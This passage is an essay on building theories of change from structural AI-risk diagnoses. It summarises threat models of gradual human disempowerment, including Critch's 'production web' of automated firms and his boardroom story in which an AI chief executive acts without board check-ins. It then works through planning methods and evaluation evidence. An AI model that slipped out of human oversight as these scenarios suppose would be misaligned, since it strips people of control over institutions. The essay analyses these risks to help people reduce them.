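# From Structural AI Risk Diagnoses to Actors and Actions: How to Build and Test a Theory of Change

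## Structural diagnoses of AI risk and what a theory of change adds

Structural AI risk is harm that arises from how AI changes incentives, power or institutions, and it does not require a single faulty system or malicious user. Researchers who study it ask why competent and well-meaning people might still produce a bad result together. Their answers are diagnoses, or claims about which mechanism produces the risk. A theory of change, a planning tool that charities and aid agencies have used for decades, is an explicit account of how someone expects an action to lead to an outcome, with the assumption behind each step. Even an excellent diagnosis can leave most of the work of building a theory of change undone.

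*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), which breaks AI catastrophes into chains of events, gives a short diagnosis of "gradual loss of control." In this pathway, AI becomes capable, so people use it widely. It displaces workers from jobs that can support them, and without wages they cannot afford what they need to survive. Because no single agent causes the harm and no single event defines it, most of the risk management has to happen downstream, by managing how AI enters society and meeting people's social and economic needs.

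Even if all of that is correct, the pathway includes no one who makes decisions, so an official in a finance ministry who reads it cannot tell whether any of it is her job. Managing how AI enters society could fall to a labour ministry, a competition authority, a trade union or a company board, and each would do something different. She would also want to know which of her decisions ought to change, and why the change would survive pressure from everyone who benefits from the current course.

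### Accident, misuse and structure

The structural perspective on AI risk goes back to Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*. At the time, most analysts sorted the dangers of AI into misuse and accidents. In misuse, people use AI unethically, most clearly when they intend harm, as with video faked for political disruption. In an accident, a system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories focus attention on the last step before the harm. Policies then target that step too, through ethical guidelines for engineers, limits on obviously dangerous technology and punishment for culprits.

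Zwetsloot and Dafoe drew the distinction by asking what would happen if one agent behaved differently. Stopping a malicious user or making an engineer more careful may greatly reduce the chance of harm. In a structural case, the risk stays roughly the same because the pressures that moved the first agent also act on the others. The two compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set the snow moving. Their historical example is the European railway system before the First World War. On one prominent but still contested reading, interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise, even though the trains worked well and nobody misused them.

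AI can change the structure around it. If better data processing let one state track another's hidden missiles and submarines, the second state would have reason to strike early in a crisis, even if no AI system took part in the fighting. Structure can also change how people build and use AI. When an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in early 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected her early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look bad compared with competitors' cars. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit.

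The Uber crash was also an accident, so the categories overlap. If "structural risk" covers only cases where structural causes matter most, its boundaries are vague, as *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* (2022) acknowledges. It seems better to treat structure as one kind of cause that can sit alongside bad intent and incompetence. Even when a cause is structural, particular people can still have decisions to make. In the Uber case, someone turned off the brake, someone set the targets, and a regulator could have demanded a working brake before allowing the car on the road.

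Zwetsloot and Dafoe's proposals are general. They wanted social scientists and historians to join the discussion of AI policy, and more thought about collective norms and institutions. They wrote that a working norm needs a shared definition of the problem, agreement on limits, technical means to monitor compliance, and political means to punish violations. They did not say who should build any particular norm.

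### Competitive delegation

Competitive delegation means handing decisions to AI to avoid losing ground to rivals who do so. The AI researcher Andrew Critch described where this might lead in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). "Multipolar" here means that several powerful actors compete and none dominates.

His main story begins with software that analyzes a company's cash flows, work and staff relations and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can also manage their staff directly. Companies that don't automate fall behind, so firms in nearly every industry do, and some automate even the chief executive's job. The most automated firms close deals fastest and start trading largely with one another, in materials, construction, utilities and manufacturing, until this "production web" needs nothing from companies outside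 it. Its goods are cheap and plentiful, which makes harm hard to prove in court under the consumer welfare standard in antitrust law. Regulators lose track of what the firms are doing. By the time people agree that the firms no longer serve them, they depend on the firms too much to stop them. Eventually the web uses up land, water and oxygen that humans need but machines don't.

Critch then changes the details. In one retelling, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate to keep up, and governments demand detailed reports until countries with looser rules attract the business. The ending is the same each time. He calls such a process a robust agent-agnostic process, because it tends towards one result whichever agents carry out which steps. He compares it to a group walking to a restaurant. A walker who gets distracted catches up, and the group still arrives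 if someone else takes the lead. It can even be easier to talk the whole group out of going than to talk one person out of it.

A competitive feedback loop keeps the production web on course by rewarding whoever produces faster and eliminating whoever does not. Critch thinks two kinds of remedy are probably both necessary. The first gives each agent strong preferences against pushing humans aside, and the second reduces competitive pressure to a tolerable level and introduces more cooperative ways of interacting. He admits that the second still requires someone to work out what "tolerable" means in a given industry and what the people in that industry would accept as more cooperative.

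Some readers objected that the story assumes badly built AI, since an AI chief executive that really served its board would warn the directors. Critch replies that the board at first holds regular check-ins with the AI, but these slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to act without them. The AI may warn that its decisions will then match the directors' wishes less closely, and they go ahead anyway. Every board would prefer that all of them stopped, but none can secure that agreement. This part of the story is the most useful to a planner because only here does a identifiable group of people make a decision at a known moment. The case is invented, though, and Critch doesn't measure how strong the pressure to drop check-ins is in any real industry.

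### Eroding human influence

The second diagnosis, gradual disempowerment, starts from the institutions that people already live under. In *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argued that humanity could permanently lose control without any sudden takeover. The argument appeared in January 2025 and again at a machine-learning conference that July.

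The argument is roughly that economies, states and cultures now serve human preferences fairly well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy, and they depend on human labour and thought, which creates an incentive to keep people alive and reasonably content. This dependence is easy to miss because nobody has ever seen a society without it. On this view, both the steering and the dependence weaken as AI replaces human work and judgement. Where a system already rewards something that is bad for people, AI may pursue the reward more effectively than people did.

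The losses then spread between systems. A company that profits from replacing its staff can spend the money on influencing policy and public opinion, and friendlier rules let it replace more staff. Governments also have less reason to treat citizens well if they no longer need them, since that need is largely why they have done so, as the co-author David Duvenaud told Robert Wiblin. If people keep losing influence in every system at once, they end up unable to influence events or command resources, possibly including those they need to survive.

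None of this requires AI systems to disobey anyone or conspire. The economist Tyler Cowen objected that he saw no real argument that AI systems would collude against humans. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* (2025), answered that Cowen was rebutting a claim the paper does not make.

Critics have also questioned the premises. Mowshowitz, who otherwise enthusiastically endorses the argument, thinks "fairly well" is too generous to existing institutions, because they often serve people badly and get by on having so much surplus to waste. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that several gradual scenarios assume technical progress in AI continues uninterrupted while people lose their influence. This assumption deserves scrutiny, since a society in which most people have lost their income might struggle to pay for ever better AI.

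### Whether well-aligned AI would protect people

The main objection to gradual disempowerment is that people need not lose control even when AI does most of the work. Suppose engineers solve alignment in the everyday sense, so that each AI system does what its user or developer wants. People could then ask their AI systems where events are heading and use them to protect their interests. In the 2025 discussion on the forum LessWrong, critics stressed that this would take little coordination. Shareholders, directors and officials want to keep their power, and they would ask for advice before accepting an arrangement that took it away.

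Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies AI-enabled power grabs, worked through the objection sector by sector in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which he describes as very rough notes. He argues that wages may disappear, but some people will still own capital, and AI can invest it for them. If AI systems earn money of their own, governments can tax it. People with money to spend will decide which films and ideas find an audience. As for the state, Davidson counts only dozens of people in control of the leading governments and AI companies, and he asks why they would compete so viciously that they all lose, even with truthful AI warning them throughout. He concedes that most of humanity could lose out to a small elite. But he guesses that a world where alignment is solved and everyone is still disempowered is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power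 or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

Kulveit's reply depends on whom the AI serves. Institutions will deploy much of it, and he expects them to align it to institutional interests, which can differ from those of the people nominally in charge. A minister or chief executive often serves the organisation more than they control it. Formal ownership can also outlast control. For example, Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the King's name, but the King has almost no say in how the government spends it. Income from capital depends on a state that enforces property rights, and a person who loses her savings when no one will hire her has no other means of support. Whoever produces most of the culture also helps to shape what consumers want. Davidson was not persuaded, and asked why the heads of a government would fail to see this coming and change the AI's goals.

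A defender of the paper simplified the dispute to two competing teams of people and AI. Team A asks its AI to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week. Team B asks for the same thing on condition that its humans stay in charge. The defender predicted that if only the stronger team survives, A wins and its humans no longer rule. A critic replied that B's AI could compete in exactly the same way and still defer to its humans on how to use the winnings, so the condition would put B at almost no disadvantage. Even if alignment proved difficult, it would delay B only once. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether keeping humans in charge sets a competitor back once or continually. Neither side had a measurement, and the answer could well differ between a bank and an army.

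Davidson also complained that the paper is too abstract for him to judge how strong the harmful incentives would be. Mowshowitz, from the opposite camp, had a related worry about its remedies. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring human influence, and he asks what anyone would do if they found it had fallen. They suggest taxing AI revenues, and he wonders how a government would distinguish those revenues from human income once people act on AI instructions. They also suggest human oversight of key decisions, but he expects the overseers to defer to the AI because they know that they understand less than it does and that employers can replace them if they slow things down. Kulveit and colleagues themselves wrote that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

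### Where theory of change came from

Aid agencies faced a more modest form of this problem in the 1960s. The US Agency for International Development (USAID) could count what its projects spent and built, but many plans were too vague to show whether the projects had achieved anything. Around 1970 the consulting firm Practical Concepts gave the agency the logical framework, or logframe, a table in which planners fix a project's activities, outputs, outcomes, indicators and assumptions in advance. Other donors adopted it, though many users came to find it rigid.

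Theory of change, under that name, owes much to efforts to improve poor neighbourhoods in American cities. In the 1990s foundations were funding programmes that tried to improve schools, housing, health and employment in one district at once. Evaluators struggled with these programmes because a whole neighbourhood has no obvious comparison group and the programmes kept changing. Carol Weiss, an evaluation scholar at Harvard, proposed in her 1995 essay *Nothing as Practical as Good Theory* that evaluators first ask the people involved to spell out why they expected the work to succeed, and then check whether each step happened. Job training for disadvantaged young people, for example, rests on the theory that they are out of work because they lack skills and habits that employers want. If the area has no jobs, the training will not get them work, however good the teaching is.

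The Aspen Institute, a US policy organisation, published the essay through its roundtable on community initiatives and later developed the idea into a planning method. Foundations adopted the method, and aid agencies followed. By 2012 Britain's Department for International Development had commissioned a review of how organisations were using it.

A fire service that gives away smoke alarms to reduce deaths in house fires illustrates the basic terms of a theory of change. Its inputs are the money, alarms and staff hours it uses. The output is what it directly delivers, such as 10,000 alarms handed out. The outcome is a change in what the recipients do, which here means fitting the alarms and keeping them working. The impact is the lasting result the service wants, fewer deaths. An assumption is a condition that must hold for one step to lead to the next, for example that tenants are allowed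 to drill into their ceilings, or that people don't remove the batteries after a false alarm.

Assumptions like these do fail. In a randomised trial reported in 2002, Carolyn DiGuiseppi and colleagues found that giving out free smoke alarms in deprived parts of inner London did not reduce fire injuries, mostly because few households had installed and maintained them. Counting only the alarms handed out would have made the programme look successful.

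### Explaining a harm and explaining how to reduce it

An explanation of harm traces how causes lead to damage, while a theory of change traces how one actor's decision would reduce it. A theory of change therefore needs facts that the explanation can leave out, such as what the actor would otherwise have done, what the actor would have to give up, and how everyone else would respond. The best action may not address any of the causes. For example, a fire service's best option for preventing deaths may be smoke alarms, which play no part in how fires start.

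The largest cause of a structural risk may be a poor place to intervene. Competitive pressure drives the whole production web, but nobody has the authority to order less of it. How often a board reviews its AI's decisions is a much smaller cause, but a legislature or a stock exchange could write a rule about it. The rule might still achieve nothing if companies moved to countries without it, as they do in one of Critch's retellings.

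Critch declined to offer solutions in his post, on the ground that bad things can happen even if nobody knows how to stop them. That is a fair defence of a diagnosis, but it is less help to someone deciding how to spend a research budget. Suppose a team studies his boardroom story in real companies and finds that firms with fewer check-ins grow faster and drift further from what their directors want. The inputs are two years of salaries, the output is a paper, and the hoped-for impact is that people keep control of their companies. To get from the paper to that impact there has to be an outcome, in which someone acts differently because of the paper, and the team has not yet said who. A securities regulator might require firms to disclose how they supervise their AI. Insurers might charge more to cover directors who do not supervise it. Directors might also notice that the firms with fewer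 check-ins grew faster and cancel their own, which would work against the impact the team wanted.

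## Turning a diagnosis into a causal chain

The team still has to find someone who would act differently because of the boardroom study. One way is to draw the diagnosis as a diagram, find a place in it where a change in someone's behaviour would help, and work backward from there to something the team can do itself. In a simpler, hypothetical case, employers start letting AI choose whom to hire because their rivals do, and over time their managers lose the skill to judge applicants.

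### Drawing the diagnosis

The planner first restates the diagnosis as variables, which are quantities that can rise or fall, such as the share of hiring decisions that employers leave to AI or the number of applications a typical manager reads in a month. "Recruitment culture" doesn't qualify, because two people could disagree about whether it had gone up. An arrow from one variable to another means a change in the first causes a change in the second. The arrow gets a plus sign if the two variables move in the same direction and a minus sign if they move in opposite directions.

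In the recruitment case, the arrows form two feedback loops. In the first, employers who delegate can make offers sooner, so slower rivals lose good applicants and delegate too. In the second, managers who read fewer applications get worse at reading them, trust themselves less and leave more to the AI. A loop with an even number of minus signs amplifies a rise in delegation, while one with an odd number counteracts it. The second loop has two minus signs, because more delegation means less practice and less skill means more delegation, so it keeps delegation growing.

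Another loop may also slow delegation. When the AI picks some bad employees, managers complain and the firm delegates less. But managers can only complain about bad choices they recognise, so losing their skill would also weaken this loop. This effect is easy to miss in a written diagnosis, which usually follows one chain at a time.

*Does this policy work here?* (Cartwright, Munro and Kelters, 2025), a guide to using evidence in policy design, recommends "unwinding" loops into a sequence in time, because nothing can cause something that happened before it. When managers delegate in 2027, they get less practice that year, so they are less skilled in 2028 and delegate more. The loop shows why delegation keeps growing, but the unwound version is more useful for planning because it gives dates for checking whether each step has happened.

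### How much the loops add

Suppose employers in some industry leave 20% of hiring decisions to AI, and a cheap new screening tool raises that by 10 percentage points. Suppose also that each 10-point rise leads employers to delegate a further 6 points. Then the first 10 points bring on another 6, those bring on 3.6, and those bring on about 2.2. The additions keep shrinking, and their total approaches

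10 / (1 − 0.6) = 25 points.

So delegation settles at 45%, although the tool alone would have raised it only to 30%. The feedback strength, 0.6, is the size of each rise as a fraction of the previous one. If something cuts it to 0.3, the total rise is 10 / (1 − 0.3), or about 14 points, and delegation settles at about 34%. These numbers are illustrative.

Halving the first push to 5 points would have done slightly better, with a total of 12.5. But next year's tool will bring another push, and weaker feedback would reduce the effect of that one too. Cutting feedback also helps much more when the feedback is strong. With feedback of 0.9, a 10-point push would eventually add 100 points, which is more than these employers have left to delegate. Halving the push would reduce that to 50, while halving the feedback would reduce it to about 18. With feedback of 1 or above, the additions never shrink,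 and delegation rises until something outside the formula stops it.

The formula assumes that the feedback is equally strong in every round. It might weaken if the employers most eager to copy their rivals do so first, or strengthen as managers fall out of practice. Reversing the change may also take longer than making it, since managers who have forgotten how to read an application can't quickly take the work back. Even so, the formula shows how measuring too early can understate the effect. If each round takes a year, an evaluator who measures right after the first push will find only 10 of the eventual 25 points.

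### Choosing the behaviour to change

If half of the feedback comes from the race to make offers and half from managers' loss of skill, removing either would reduce it from 0.6 to 0.3. The race is hard to slow from outside, because a firm that slows alone loses applicants. Keeping managers in practice takes a firm some time, but probably less than it would lose by giving up the AI, so the skill loop looks like the easier place to start.

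The planner then has to name the behaviour that should change, in words that an observer could check. "Store managers rank one batch of applicants in five before they can see the AI's ranking" is much better than "Managers value their own judgement", which fails because nobody can observe it. The ranking practice keeps managers reading applications and gives the firm human rankings to compare with the AI's.

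### Working backward

*Backward mapping* (Elmore, 1979) named and described a way of planning that starts with the specific behaviour at the lowest level that makes a policy necessary. The planner then moves up one level at a time, asking how far each unit can affect that behaviour and what it would need to do so. Resources should go to the units that can affect it most. Elmore contrasted this with the usual way of planning, in which a legislature sets an objective, an agency writes rules and local offices carry them out. He objected that planning in this order assumes the people at the top control what happens below them.

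In a large retailer, the lowest level is a store manager with forty applications to review and a shift to run. Her area manager could tell her to read some of them herself, but the software would still show her the AI's ranking first. The company's recruitment director could have the software hide that ranking and could count the reading time as part of the job, but would need some evidence that the change is worthwhile. A labour ministry could require human review of hiring decisions by law, but its inspectors would mostly see records of managers clicking "approve", so it has less influence over whether anyone read the applications. On Elmore's test, the recruitment director is the person to approach, though a plan that started from the ministry might never have mentioned her.

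The Center for Theory of Change, which promotes the Aspen Institute's version of the method, uses almost the same name for a somewhat different exercise. In its guide, *Backwards Mapping and Connecting Outcomes*, planners write the long-term outcome at the top of the page. Underneath, they write what has to be in place before that outcome can happen, and draw arrows up from these preconditions. They then do the same for each precondition, until they reach changes that could happen soon. The result is an outcomes pathway. The Center's example is Project Superwomen, a programme whose long-term outcome is lasting employment at a livable wage for survivors of domestic abuse. The designers decided that women would first need coping skills, marketable skills and appropriate workplace behaviour, and then asked what each of those would require.

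Taplin and Clark (2012), in *Theory of Change Basics*, ask groups to leave out their own activities until the pathway is finished. A group may then find that a programme it already runs has no place on the pathway, and Taplin and Clark advise against forcing it in. They also distinguish preconditions from assumptions. In an employment scheme, decent jobs may be a precondition because the scheme has to bring them about. The buses that take people to those jobs are an assumption because they already run and the group expects them to continue. The theory still fails if the bus company cancels the route.

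Some groups have a larger goal than they could achieve on their own. Taplin and Clark have them draw a dashed line, called an accountability ceiling, and put that goal above it. In the recruitment case, "managers at this retailer can still judge applicants" would go below the line and "people keep their influence over the economy" above it, because nobody running a trial in a shop could be held responsible for that wider outcome.

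A planner can usefully combine the two kinds of backward mapping, using an outcomes pathway to work out which preconditions are needed and Elmore's questions to work out who could bring them about. Preconditions are states of the world, so a group can finish an outcomes pathway without naming anyone who will act. Elmore's levels are made up of people and offices, but he needs a target behaviour before he can start.

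### What each link needs

Each link in the causal chain needs an actor, a changed behaviour, a reason for the change and a sign that would show the link had failed. In the recruitment case, the research team first asks the retailer's recruitment director to run a trial. The team can't know whether she will agree until it asks, but if she does, the links might be as follows.

| Who acts | What they do differently | Why they would | Sign of failure |
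|---|---|---|---|
| The recruitment director | Starts a trial in 20 stores | She can't tell whether the AI rejects good applicants, and staff turnover is expensive | No store has started within three months |
| Managers in those stores | Rank one batch of applicants in five before seeing the AI's ranking | The software hides the AI's ranking until they finish, and the time counts as work | Most rankings take less than a minute |
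| The same managers | Overrule the AI when they have good grounds | They have seen how their earlier choices turned out | They almost never overrule it, or the people they choose leave sooner |
| The recruitment director | Extends the practice to every store | Lower turnover saves more than the extra time costs | She ends the trial to save time, even though turnover fell |
| Recruitment directors at rival firms | Adopt the same practice | They want the same savings | No rival has adopted it a year after the results came out |

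The plan depends most on the last row, because one retailer barely affects the industry's total, but that row also has the weakest reason. Rivals might well value speed more than lower turnover. A team that notices this early can look for a stronger reason, such as better terms from a large insurer for firms with trained recruiters, before spending a year on the trial.

The column of reasons deserves the most work. Cartwright and colleagues illustrate this with a tax on sugary drinks in Barbados. In the plan, one arrow links higher shop prices to lower sales, which could happen in at least two ways. Shoppers might buy less because the drinks cost more, if they notice the increase and care about it more than they like the drink. Or the price might remind them of the government's health warnings, which requires them to connect the price with the tax, remember the warnings and care about their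 health. The government should worry about the size of the tax if it relies on price, and about how well the tax is publicized if it relies on the reminder.

Cartwright and colleagues use "support factors" for the conditions a cause needs to work. "Derailers" stop it from working, "detractors" weaken it, and "safeguards" protect it from both. In Barbados, manufacturers found cheaper ways to make the drinks, so they did not need to raise prices as much. This detractor would have been hard to guard against. In the retailer's trial, managers can learn from their earlier choices only if they are still in the job when the results come in, so high turnover among managers would derail the link. As a safeguard, the company could report after three months on which recruits had stayed.

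The sign of failure needs a number and a date, or people will argue about it afterwards. Taplin and Clark's rule for indicators is to state how many of whom will reach what level by when. For the second row, the team might expect managers in 16 of the 20 stores to rank 50 applicants each by the end of June. Timing and size also help to rule out coincidence. If turnover fell sharply in the first week of the trial, before any new recruit could have started, the managers' rankings can't be the cause.

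### Common faults

Published theory-of-change diagrams often have carefully labeled boxes but unlabeled arrows. In *Representing Theories of Change*, Davies (2018) considers poor description of the connections between events a widespread weakness and explains how it makes a theory harder to evaluate. He took his examples from the internet, so they show that such diagrams are easy to find, but not how common they are.

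Bare arrows are especially unhelpful when several point to the same box, because a reader can't tell whether all the causes are necessary, any one is enough, or only certain combinations work. For example, store managers may need both practice at reading applications and feedback on how their recruits turned out. If so, a retailer that pays only for the practice will see no benefit.

Adding a list of assumptions to the diagram does not fill this gap. A blog post from 3ie, an organisation that funds impact evaluations, points out that assuming an activity will lead to a result is different from having a theory of why it would. For example, "We assume that managers will use the new procedure" only repeats the arrow in words, whereas "Managers will use it because the software won't show them the AI's ranking until they do" gives a reason that someone could check.

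Naming "policymakers" as the actor is another common way to leave a link unfinished, because a minister and a procurement official make different decisions. Researchers seem to have particular trouble with this step. *Our approach to Theory of change in research* (2026), a guide from the Agile Initiative, a research programme at Oxford, says that the programme's teams find outcomes the hardest part of a plan to articulate, and advises them to think hard about what they want people to do with their research. A simple test is to replace "policymakers" with a job title and a decision, and see whether the sentence is still believable.

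Plans also tend to leave out loops and side effects. In a comment on Davies's paper, the evaluator Michael Bamberger complained that many theories of change cover only the intended results, even when earlier research has documented unintended ones. For example, programmes that give women more economic or political power have often led to more domestic violence. He added that many theories treat a project's surroundings as more or less stable. That would be a serious mistake in the recruitment case, where the retailer's rivals may hire faster every year that the trial runs.

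Bamberger also complained that, in his experience, an outside consultant often does much of the work on the theory at the start of a project, and then hardly anyone looks at it again until it is time to write the final evaluation. He acknowledged many exceptions. A listed assumption is of little use if nobody has the job of checking it. In the recruitment plan, someone should look at how long the managers' rankings take in the first month, while the team can still change the software.

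### Whether drawing a theory of change helps

The most detailed count of what these theories contain comes from public health. Breuer, Lee and colleagues (2016), in *Using theory of change to design and evaluate public health interventions*, searched journals, funders' websites and other sources in late 2013 for work that used the term "theory of change". They found 62 papers, most of them about programmes in the United States or Britain. Of these, 44 showed or described the theory itself:

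| What the theory included | Number of the 44 |
|---|---|
| The long-term change | 40 |
| The steps towards it | 33 |
| The context | 24 |
| The actors in that context | 13 |
| Assumptions | 7 |
| Indicators | 4 |

Most of these theories contained a goal and a sequence of steps, but fewer than a third included the actors and only about one in six gave assumptions. The evaluations had similar gaps. Among all 62 papers, two described evaluations guided by testing the theory's assumptions, four identified a point where the theory had failed, and three reported unexpected consequences. Only two explicitly described using the theory to choose indicators for monitoring the work.

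These figures probably make practice look somewhat worse than it was. Authors short of space may leave out assumptions they discussed at length in a workshop, and Breuer and colleagues did not contact them to check. One reviewer extracted all the data, and nobody repeated the work. The reviewers also did not grade the papers, because there were no agreed standards for a good theory of change. Even so, they thought that many teams had drawn up their theories superficially and then made little use of them.

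Coryn and colleagues (2011) had earlier reached a similar verdict on a wider set of programmes. They reviewed 45 evaluations from 1990 to 2009 that claimed to follow a programme's theory, in fields that included education, crime and transport as well as health. They compared each one with the principles set out by the approach's leading writers. Under these principles, evaluators should work out the theory, use it to set their questions and plan the study, measure the things it mentions, and then explain what caused the results. Coryn and colleagues reported that evaluators did not make meaningful use of the theory in setting their questions, or in planning and interpreting their studies. Few of these evaluations used the term "theory of change", but evaluators seem to have been writing down theories and then ignoring them before the term became popular.

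Neither review shows that drawing a theory of change improves a programme's results. Both examined how people use and report theories, and neither compared programmes that had one with similar programmes that did not. Wider research on evaluation has the same limitation, as most of the 257 studies covered by *A decade of research on evaluation* (2017) only describe what evaluators do. Comparing existing programmes would not settle the question, because a well-run organisation is more likely both to plan carefully and to succeed. Nobody appears to have run a fair test, which would randomly assign half of a group of teams with similar projects to draw a theory of change while the rest spent the same hours on ordinary planning.

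Doubts about the method have grown along with its use. Vogel, Wood and Aston (2026) defend it in *Countering Misunderstanding and Misuses of Theories of Change*, arguing that people often misunderstand it, misuse it or show too little imagination about what it could be. The two reviews suggest they are right about the misuse. But the defence would be more convincing with examples of programmes that used the method properly and did better as a result, because if every disappointing case counts as misuse, no result could count against the method.

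For now, the best argument for drawing a theory of change is that it takes little time. A team could fill in the recruitment table in an afternoon, while the trial would take at least a year. If the team finds even one hopeless link before the trial starts, the table will have been well worth the time.

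## Asking who would act on the finding

The recruitment plan starts from a director with a decision to make. Research on structural risk more often starts from a question, and the team looks for readers once the paper is finished, when it is too late to change what they measured. A team can look earlier by trying to complete one sentence before the work begins:

*If we find X and not Y, actor A, who has power P and would otherwise do B, will do C by date D.*

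Actor A is the addressee, a specific person or body that has the power to act on the finding and faces a decision the finding could change. The addressee test is a working test, not a standard instrument with a name and a literature, and nobody has checked whether teams that use it do more useful research.

The question in the boardroom study might be "How does competition affect the delegation of company decisions to AI?" Whether the answer is that competition speeds up delegation or slows it down, a securities regulator, an insurer and a company director could all read the paper with interest and carry on as before.

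A sharper version is "Do companies whose boards review their AI's decisions less than once a quarter face more lawsuits against their directors?" The finding could be addressed to the head of underwriting at an insurer that covers directors against such lawsuits. If companies with few reviews face at least a fifth more claims, she will ask about reviews on the application form and charge more where they are rare, starting with the January renewals. She has the power to set the form and the price, and without this finding she would renew every policy on last year's terms.

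Trying to fill in the sentence exposes problems while they are still easy to fix. If she would raise the price whatever the team found, she doesn't need the study. If a pricing committee has the final say, the team should be talking to the committee. If the results arrive in February, they will probably go unused for a year.

The team can't guess what she would do with the finding. It could show her two invented results and ask how she would act on each, but people tend to overstate how much evidence would move them. Her willingness to give something up for the answer, such as staff time or access to her claims files, is a better sign that she would act on it. If she is willing, the team may be able to work with her directly, as what planners call a boundary partner.

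Sharpening the question can also make the answer less relevant. Lawsuits are a poor measure of whether people are losing control of companies, since a firm could drift far from its directors' wishes without anyone suing. The team has to decide whether the narrower answer still bears on the risk it cares about.

### What a finding is worth

Economists define the "value of information" as how much a piece of research improves the outcome of a decision, on average. Suppose a harm of 10 has a 30% chance of being real, and acting to prevent it costs 4. Acting would prevent an average harm of 3, which is less than the cost, so the actor does nothing.

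Now suppose that perfect research would reveal whether the harm is real. There is a 30% chance that it is, in which case the actor gains 10 − 4 = 6 by acting. Otherwise she does nothing, as before. The research is therefore worth 0.3 × 6 = 1.8. If she heeds it only one time in four, it is worth 0.45, and a study that costs 1 would no longer be worth doing.

Real studies are sometimes wrong. If a study gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether or not the harm is real, it will report a harm in 38% of cases (24% correctly and 14% as false alarms). Acting on every report gains 0.24 × 10 − 0.38 × 4 = 0.88. A study that is right 60% of the time is worth nothing to this actor, because a report of harm raises the chance that the harm is real to only 0.39. Acting on that report would prevent 3.9 on average but cost 4.

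| The study is right | She always heeds it | She heeds it half the time | She heeds it one time in four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 1.80 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| 80% of the time | 0.88 | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| 60% of the time | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a study is 80% reliable and an actor heeds it one time in four, getting her to heed it twice as often would be worth almost as much as making the study infallible (0.44 against 0.45). Researchers usually put far more effort into making the study reliable.

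The value of the research also depends on what the actor already believes. If she thinks the harm is 90% likely, she will act anyway, and perfect research would save her the cost of 4 only one time in ten, which is worth 0.4. Research is worth most to someone who is undecided about whether to act, which here means someone who puts the chance of harm at about 40%.

All of this assumes that whoever pays the 4 cares about the whole 10. With structural risks, much of the harm usually falls on other people. If the insurer would bear only 3 of it, paying 4 to act is a bad deal for her even when she is certain the harm is real, so further evidence about the harm would not change her decision.

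### Research with a use in mind

A researcher might object that this turns science into consultancy. The political scientist Donald Stokes gave the best-known reply in *Pasteur's Quadrant* (1997), which separates two questions that people often treat as one: whether researchers want to understand something basic, and whether they have a use in mind. Niels Bohr studied the atom only to understand it, Thomas Edison worked on electric lighting to make something useful, and Louis Pasteur wanted both. Pasteur helped brewers and distillers whose products were spoiling, and learned what microbes do in the process. Stokes called this use-inspired basic research. A study of why boards stop reviewing their AI could also be of this kind, since it might improve an insurer's form and show something general about how people supervise machines.

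Having a use in mind doesn't guarantee that the intended users can use the result. Sarewitz and Pielke (2007), in *The neglected heart of science policy*, treat research as the supply of information and decision-makers as the demand for it, and ask whether the two match. Their main example is climate science. The United States spent more than $25 billion on its global change research programme between 1989 and 2003, partly to give decision-makers usable knowledge. But scientific bodies set most of the agenda with international emissions treaties in mind, and farmers, city planners and water managers had little say. When Sarewitz and Pielke criticised this, seven leading climate scientists replied that the pursuit of understanding was the basic driver of their field, and that they did not try to reduce uncertainty mainly to help policymakers.

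That aim is reasonable, but it differs from the one that helped to justify the money. Sarewitz and Pielke had not measured the mismatch either, and offered it as a hypothesis that someone should test. They proposed mapping what users need and what researchers produce, then comparing the two. Sometimes nobody is producing what users need. In other cases the information exists but they don't use it, as happened with some regional river forecasts. More research helps only with the first problem. In the boardroom case, the insurer's own claims files might already contain the answer, and then she needs an analyst for a month rather than a two-year study.

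Cash and colleagues (2003), in *Knowledge systems for sustainable development*, argued that information is more likely to lead to action when it is salient, credible and legitimate. Information is salient if it bears on the decision the user faces, and credible if the user has good reason to think it true. It is legitimate if the people affected regard the process that produced it as fair. Improving one of these qualities can weaken another. If the underwriter picks which companies the team studies, the results will be more relevant to her decision, but the companies may say that she picked them to justify a price rise.

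Matching research to demand also favours whoever can best express a demand. Sarewitz and Pielke cite the estimate that only about 10% of the world's biomedical research budget goes to the diseases that cause about 90% of its health problems. The addressee test has the same weakness, because insurers and ministries are easy to name and have obvious powers. People who have lost their jobs to AI have a greater stake in the answer, but a team that looks only for readers with power may never ask what those workers need to know.

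### Mayors and city departments

The clearest evidence that research can change what officials do comes from Brazil. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments run with the country's confederation of municipalities. In the first, 764 local officials, mostly mayors, guessed how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their town. They could then give up tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States to learn the result of a real study.

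On average, the officials gave up tickets worth about $36. They moved their guesses towards the results they saw, and moved them further when the study was large, though probably by less than the difference in size justified. About a quarter did not change their guesses.

The second experiment tested whether learning about research changed policy. Hjort and colleagues randomly chose 881 of the 1,818 mayors at a 2016 convention in Brasília and invited them to a 45-minute session. The presenter described studies in which reminder letters had led more people to pay their taxes. About 38% of the invited mayors came. Between 15 and 24 months later, surveyors phoned the town halls and asked whether they sent reminders. In the control group, 32% did. Attending the session raised the chance that a town hall sent reminders by about 10 percentage points.

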